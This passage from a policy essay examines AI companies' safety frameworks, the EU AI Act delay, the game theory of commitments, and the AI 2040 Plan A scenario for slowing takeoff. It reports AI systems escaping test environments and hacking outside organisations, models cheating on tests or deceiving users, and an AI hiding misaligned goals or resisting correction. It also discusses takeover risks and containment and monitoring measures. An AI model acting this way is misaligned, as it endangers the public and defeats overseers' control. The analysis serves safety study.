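Anthropic then did more than its policy plainly required. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) described the company's steps as voluntary and said he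 hoped to formalise them over time. He still rejected a general pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable.

Critics were not satisfied. The day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety released a statement it had organised about the risks the company is taking, which more than 1,000 people have signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #86*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with much of what Amodei wanted from legislators but called the standard Anthropic presents to the industry "woefully inadequate".

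### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. After applying safeguards, the company would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if every rating was high or lower.

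In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this framework with a second version with two capability levels. A model with high capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would handle that risk through its other rules. It also made AI's ability to improve itself a separate category.

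OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Mengesha criticises Anthropic's similar clause for relaxing its commitments without doing anything more to limit the harm, and the same criticism could apply to OpenAI's.

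Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that OpenAI had dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes. The decision may have been reasonable, but readers who relied on the list would not have known about it.

OpenAI has also applied the framework cautiously. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

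### A law that moved its own deadline

Legislators face similar pressures. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of these systems would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Makers of AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, had until August 2027. Companies expected to prove compliance mainly by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies fell well behind schedule in writing them.

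More than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The European Commission answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. In November it proposed delaying the duties until some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to drop the link to the standards and make those two dates fixed. They kept the duties that developers of general-purpose models had been under since August 2025, and added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

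The Commission's version was closer to an adaptive plan, since it tied the start of the rules to the standards companies were waiting for. But it also let the Commission decide when to give the signal to start, and companies that wanted a longer delay would have had a reason to slow down the standards, which their own engineers help to write. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, the same companies can argue for another delay in 2027. Digital-rights groups attacked the delay as a retreat from protections that Europe had already passed. A job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects must wait 16 months longer for most of those protections.

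### Why promises weaken when they start to cost something

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), with examples that included a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there can announce that it will never build flood defences. If people believe this, they stay away and the government saves money. But people know that once there are houses on the plain, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway and the government pays for the defences.

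Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best choice at the start but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

A company that promises to pause has the same difficulty. Suppose the promise brings it trust worth 10 from staff, customers and regulators. There is a 25% chance that it will reach the threshold before its safeguards are ready. Pausing would then cost it 30 in lost sales and save it 12 in accidents and lawsuits. At the start, a promise that it keeps is worth

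10 − 0.25 × (30 − 12) = 5.5

so the company sincerely wants to make the promise and keep it. Once it reaches the threshold, it has already had the benefit of the trust, and pausing would leave it 18 worse off. It will be tempted to rewrite the policy. Outsiders who foresee this won't trust the promise in the first place, and the company gets nothing.

The company could solve this by making a broken promise cost it more than 18. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file dated if-then plans, backed by bonds or insurance that they would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers. A law with large fines would work similarly, as would a reputation, if losing it would hurt the company enough.

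Binding promises also have a drawback, which Anthropic described. A company with a large bond at stake might pause even when pausing made the world less safe, because a careless rival would take its place. Kydland and Prescott's argument helps to separate two kinds of change. An adaptive plan requires a company to change course when it has learned something. But if the company changes the plan in exactly the circumstances the plan was written for, its promise never had much value.

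By that standard, Anthropic's rewrite partly reflected new learning. The company says the thresholds turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected, and it revised the policy before a stricter level forced it to stop. But it also says it recognised from the start that it probably could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It had hoped governments would help and had no published plan in case they didn't.

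### Should a trigger act by itself?

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic tripwires. A tripwire would remove the temptation to rewrite a promise, because nobody would have to decide anything at the time. But they argue that people can't easily specify a threshold in advance, that they will dispute what it means when AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

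The first three points are strong, and the figure of 1.97 illustrates them well. A response costing billions should not depend on whether a disputed estimate is 1.97 or 2.01. The historical point is weaker. Governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed those examinations, so the example shows that milestones have little effect unless someone has committed to act on them.

Sarma and colleagues also want explicit triggers for reassessment. They suggest that planners who assume AI is far off should reconsider when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. These triggers are consistent with their warning because they start a review but leave the response open.

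The case for automatic action is that reviews can be slow, and reviewers may have reasons to find that nothing needs to change. Mengesha argues that companies resist precise triggers because vagueness leaves them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. He also cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know where the threshold for disaster was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. A precise trigger that is somewhat wrong may therefore protect people better than a vague one that everyone can interpret in their own favour.

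A threshold set too low causes false alarms, which make people demand weaker rules, while one set too high lets harm build up unnoticed.

A response can be automatic if it is cheap and easy to undo. On the Thames, operators close the Barrier when forecasts of tide and river reach set levels, and open it again hours later. Building a new barrier is expensive and hard to reverse, so people should make that decision. An AI company could automatically restrict access to a model when a test result crossed a set threshold. A named group would then have 30 days to lift the restriction and publish its reasons, or the restriction would stay. The company could still lift every restriction, but it would have to explain each decision publicly.

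### Telling an honest revision from a convenient one

A company may announce a policy change in much the same way whether it is responding to evidence or trying to save money. To tell the difference, outsiders need signs that a company trying to save money would find hard to fake.

A change to a plan is easier to trust if the planners named the reason for it beforehand. The Environment Agency had said for a decade that it would watch the sea and the Barrier, so when it moved its deadline, few people could suspect it of doing so for convenience. A reason that first appears with the change deserves more suspicion, particularly if the old rule was about to become expensive.

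One test of whether planners are responding to evidence is whether they ever tighten their rules. Evidence should sometimes show that a rule was too weak. If planners take every surprise as a reason for a looser rule, they probably wanted the looser rule already. The tightening also has to require them to give up something they value, since extra paperwork doesn't make up for a dropped safeguard.

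Outside review helps if the reviewers can see the evidence and publish their disagreement. The planners should also keep old versions of the plan public and list every change, because otherwise nobody can apply the other tests.

| Revision | Reason named beforehand | Tightened as well | Outside review | Old version and changes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rewrite, February 2026 | Partly | Mainly on disclosure | Only afterwards | Yes |
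| Anthropic's threshold decision, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with key evidence withheld | Yes |
| OpenAI's second version, April 2025 | No | Partly | Only afterwards | Incomplete list of changes |
| EU delay, agreed May 2026 | No | Yes, one new ban | Yes, through open legislative debate | Yes |

Anthropic does best on the last test. Anthropic (2026) keeps its earlier policies online with marked-up copies of recent changes. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals the company has finished or changed. One goal was to build a system that could match the combined participants in its public bug bounty at finding ways around its safeguards. The company set that goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027 and reports meeting it in October. In May, though, its policy page had no marked-up copies for the 2024 and 2026 rewrites, the changes for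 which readers would have needed them most.

The pause in November is evidence that Anthropic can tighten its practice, but it is hard to know how much the pause hurt the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but a pause that raises the share price is weak evidence of what the company would do if a pause lowered it. A policy requiring Anthropic to delay again in the same circumstances would be stronger evidence.

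The EU's delay looks worse on timing than on process. The late standards were a real problem, but the Commission could have made their completion a condition in the original law. It denied that any delay was coming, then proposed one four months later. However, elected politicians debated the proposal in public and changed it, and neither company had to allow that for its own changes.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group outside the company's management that helps choose the board. The trust cannot veto policy changes. Outside reviewers have gained some rights. Anthropic could have stopped Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) from publishing their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it cut nothing.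 By the time of METR's November assessment, reviewers had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether their conclusions depended on the cut material.

Amodei now wants a law requiring evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. That would improve the measurements, but a company could still ignore them. A legislature could have the evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, let the company propose how to respond, and allow only a public body to waive a safeguard that the threshold requires. The public body would need to have staff who understand the evidence in place before the first dispute.

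## Can people still correct their mistakes if superintelligence arrives?

Revising forecasts and changing plans both assume that people will be able to use what they learn. They have to survive the mistake, notice it, and notice it in time, and someone must have the power to correct it. For example, a public body that can enforce a safeguard is useless if it learns of a problem after the company has lost control of its AI. If each of the four conditions were 90% likely and independent of the others, all four would hold only about two-thirds of the time.

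### Surviving the mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people will not survive the mistake that matters most. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about alignment, which means giving an AI goals that match what people intend. Researchers can practise on AI that is too weak to overpower anyone, but their methods must then work on the first AI that is strong enough. The argument has four premises:

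- A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human survival could defeat any attempt to stop it.
- Developers grow AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, so they cannot choose its goals precisely, and most of the goals it might end up with would conflict with human survival.
- An AI that could win faces different choices from one that could not, so good behaviour in the weaker AI is poor evidence about the stronger one.
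- Nobody would be left to try again.

They compare the task to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but cannot bring the probe back if a fault appears in flight.

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people must succeed on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn from earlier failures. Today's models sometimes cheat on tests or deceive their users, and researchers can study why and test remedies without risking everyone's lives.

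The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the third premise, which concerns how much of that practice carries over. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the AI Futures Project, imagines a long pause for safety research before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and argues that most of the findings would have been useless afterwards. Practice also has to be very thorough. If a system has ten potentially fatal flaws and practice exposes nine, the tenth could still cause disaster.

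Yudkowsky and Soares's case would look weaker if methods developed on weak AI kept working through several large jumps in ability, or if researchers could read an AI's goals directly and correctly predict what it would do in new situations. A serious failure with no warning signs in earlier systems would count against the more hopeful view.

In July 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which their developers had not intended. Kokotajlo discussed the incidents on Lawfare's podcast the next month. The incidents fit the hopeful side's view because people survived, found out and could investigate. They also fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view, since two leading companies had failed to contain their own systems. Both sides could have predicted such an event, so it should not change either side's view much.

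### Noticing it

Kokotajlo warned in an 80,000 Hours interview that an AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer had to (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). If it did, researchers would lack the quick feedback they rely on to fix ordinary software.

The most advanced models are also getting harder to oversee, and nothing yet fully replaces reading their reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026. A year without an alarming discovery is therefore less reassuring than it used to be, although these findings do not show that any model has dangerous goals.

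Even when a company notices a problem, people outside it may not. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant warning of sudden gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, which the companies are best placed to measure. But sharing those figures may help a company's competitors or invite regulation, so each company has a reason to withhold them. Outsiders would then have to infer the speed of research from indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues think would be far less reliable. The mathematical results of autumn 2026, for example, came from unreleased models, and the public learned what those models could do when the companies chose to announce it.

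### Noticing it in time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly enough for people to correct mistakes in the ordinary ways. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, their early adoption, and society's adaptation to them. Each stage takes time, and a model's test scores do not show whether a product built on it will be useful. In their 2025 essay of the same name, the two compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

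They therefore recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A resilient society has many separate defences, so that no single failure is decisive. Governments can strengthen those defences, collect reports of accidents and adjust as they learn.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The evidence since then is mixed. METR and Epoch AI have found that high test scores still do not reliably translate into useful work, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. So does research by Kapoor and others, discussed on the Lawfare podcast, which found AI poor at proposing original research. Kokotajlo answered that *AI 2027* had not forecast that ability before mid-2027. Against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, programmers took up AI agents within months, and AI companies' revenue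 has grown much faster than forecasters expected.

The argument from slow spread is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it relies on a new model, but an AI company can use a new model for AI research as soon as it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in a late 2025 article with Kokotajlo and others that a secret explosion in AI capabilities would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Such an explosion would also be the clearest evidence against their view.

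The time people would have to correct mistakes depends on the length of takeoff, the period between AI of roughly human ability and superintelligence. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's timetable for a race in which nobody slows down. The last column of the table multiplies the speed of research by one month, about how long American officials took to change their position after Mythos.

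| Stage | Date in the scenario | Speed of AI software research | Research done in one month, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Early 2030 | 5 times today's | 5 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2030 | 25 times | 2 years |
| Better than top experts at everything | Late 2030 | 250 times | 21 years |
| Superintelligence | Early 2031 | 10,000 times | 833 years |

These speeds come from the team's own modelling, and earlier versions contained large errors. But the table shows why a delay that does little harm at the start of takeoff could be disastrous near the end. If a company at the second stage kept its best model secret for three months, outsiders would be judging AI that was about six years of research behind that model, so even those who observed carefully and updated correctly could still respond to the wrong system.

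With a takeoff of a decade or more, governments could pass a law, find its flaws and amend it. With a takeoff of a year, they would have to rely mostly on rules and equipment that already existed. With a takeoff of weeks, only automatic safeguards and people already on site could respond.

### Having the power to act

Someone who notices a fault in time may still be unable to do anything about it. A company that stops to fix its model could lose its lead to one that doesn't. Kokotajlo also worries that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court could check a president's use of advanced AI if they did not know how it had been trained or what it was doing.

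This condition is impossible to meet if the AI can resist correction. It could also fail if the AI obeys perfectly but only a few people control it, because the public might see those people's mistakes but be unable to overrule them.

### How AI 2040 would buy time

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A, which is meant to improve all four conditions by making takeoff last about six years instead of one. Under the plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence in stages, from 2030 to 2040.

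- **2029:** The two countries declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and stop training new models, though existing ones keep running. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power.
- **2030:** Training restarts. The countries agree a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Companies have to publish almost all their research, which lets rivals and academics look for dangers and helps firms in other countries catch up.
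- **2035:** AI matches or surpasses top human experts in every field, and the countries stop raising the limit.
- **2040:** After five years of work on alignment, much of it by the AIs themselves, a careful move to superintelligence begins.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the team trusts expert-level AIs to help with alignment without assuming that their goals are right. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies would monitor them. Alexander accepts that these measures could not contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes first.

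Publishing the research makes mistakes easier to notice but also helps anyone who cheats by running a secret project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* roughly estimates that full publication would give the outside world 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, but would let a secret project use 38% of all the progress made. If auditors instead worked in isolation and could share almost nothing, a secret project could use only 7% of the progress, but the public would learn nothing useful.

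A longer delay carries its own risks, so the team did not simply choose the longest one it could. One member estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or badly degrade within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is 6.7% a year and 82% over 25 years. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before Russia and the United States let the last one lapse in 2026. He adds that a secret project might catch up after a decade or more, and that better technology will eventually let people train dangerous AI on small computers.

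### What stays reversible

Plan A relies more on bigger data centres than on better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once it leaks. New data centres would have kill switches that both the United States and China could use. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other country could easily reach them. If the deal between the two countries collapsed, both would lose their new data centres and be left with roughly the computing power they had before it began.

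If they did not destroy the data centres, they would be in more danger than if they had never made a deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the accumulated computing power to fuel stacked around a fire. On its figures, the world would have 100 times as much by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project has estimated that each tenfold increase would make a runaway takeoff about five times faster, though Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his guess was about three. If s is that figure,

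length of takeoff = original length ÷ s^(number of tenfold increases)

| If a one-year takeoff resumed in | At 5 times per tenfold increase | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Forethought doubts that either government would actually destroy the data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that attacking would bring retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage a government from using the switch, since it would lose its own data centres too. To prevent a quick rebuild, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. A president seems unlikely to do that within days because of a disputed report of cheating.

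Forethought leans towards a different order, in which countries first stop adding computing power and let software improve slowly. If this approach proved unsafe, they could still build more data centres later, but few governments would agree to demolish existing ones. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily, and some improvements may make an AI's reasoning harder to read. Forethought is not sure which order is safer, but stopping the growth of computing power first seems better because that choice is easier to reverse.

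Even under Plan A, people would eventually lose the ability to reverse course. Hamamoto notes that by 2040, people in the story have handed over so much to AI that they could no longer shut it all down if they wanted to. They would still face the first critical attempt that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, though after ten more years of practice.

### Would the two countries agree?

*AI 2040* deliberately assumes that American leaders make good decisions, while other countries behave realistically. In its scenario, China signs an agreement with the United States because it is losing the race and also fears losing control of AI. Neither country has to trust the other, because each can inspect the other.

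*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an outside critique, questions whether China would see things this way. China is only about eight months behind the United States in AI models and ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, so its leaders may not believe they need saving. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is fair, but the plan needs both countries to want a deal at the same time.

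The critique's most serious objection is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American experts think the company should stop, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other before compromising. Countries would reasonably want to know what steps come between an argument like that and the destruction of their data centres. A forbidden takeoff might also be harder to establish than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because the evidence might be the opinions of experts who disagree. Kokotajlo invited better proposals and said that even loosely organised bargaining would be better than the present situation.

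The inspections could also do harm. The critique warns that in an economy that runs on AI, equipment for checking how people use it could let governments read nearly everything. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A would still work with far more private use of AI than the scenario allows, and that surveillance could be worse in an AI race.

Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, thinks Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* calls the plan extremely iterative, because it gives people ten more years to experiment with AI and its regulation. The extra time would help people learn from mistakes about AI, but if putting the data centres in Mongolia proved to be a mistake, correcting it could bring down the deal.

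### The fallback plans

The AI Futures Project also describes what the United States might do instead. The middle two columns of this table are Lifland's estimates, which assume that each attempt starts in early 2029. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. The last column gives the range of five team members' estimates.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
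|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company gives up part of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Plan S would stop frontier development indefinitely. The team thinks it might be better than Plan A, partly because regulators without expertise would be less likely to get it wrong. The team still prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse eventually, with less safety research done by then.

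The estimates for Plan A depend heavily on how well governments carry it out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future after ten well-run years, 50% after a crude slowdown enforced only by limits on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. It warns that a premature or badly run slowdown could do more harm than good by using up political support and leaving more computing power for the next race.

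After the July escapes, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development.

### If the forecast or the view of the danger is wrong

People who think AI is less dangerous than the team does could reasonably reject Plan A even if they accept its reasoning. Let d be the risk of an AI takeover without the plan. Suppose that the deal has a 50% chance of breaking down, that the risk is 5% if it holds, and that the risk is x if it breaks down. The plan reduces the overall risk if

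0.5 × 5% + 0.5x < d, which means x < 2d − 5%

Lifland's figures put d at 75%, so the plan would help however badly a breakdown went. For someone who puts d at 40%, it would help as long as a breakdown left the risk below 75%. But for someone who starts at 10%, it would help only if a breakdown raised the risk to less than 15%, which is hard to believe of a takeoff lasting days. (The calculation leaves out other dangers, such as a dictator using AI to seize power.)

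The plan could also prove unnecessary if AI progress stalls. Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this really matters. By then, though, companies would already have stopped training for a time and published their trade secrets, and American firms would have given up much of their lead over China. The inspection equipment would be a smaller loss, at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt more like Plan S, admits that verification could leak sensitive information and that a halt would be costly for industry and financial markets.

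Alexander argues that delay would do little harm to living standards, because expert-level AI would already bring most of the benefits. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Hamamoto quotes the economic commentator James Pethokoukis, who seriously doubts that such growth is realistic. If he is right, new medicines and higher incomes would arrive later than projected in the plan. But slower growth might also mean a slower takeoff, which would make the plan less necessary.

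The more pressing possibility in December 2026 is that AI will come too soon for Plan A. The scenario puts the deal in 2029, and Alexander thinks the full inspection technology would take one or two years to prepare. If the team's November forecast is right and AI replaces human AI researchers in 2027, a government following the published timetable would start negotiating after the time when it most needed the deal. The countries could start earlier with declarations and simple inspections, but they would have to trust each other more.

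Kokotajlo now regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario until China agrees. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn a lot from American models. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research, and suggested cutting this to about 10%. Congress could impose that limit without a treaty and lift it if the danger proved smaller than he fears.
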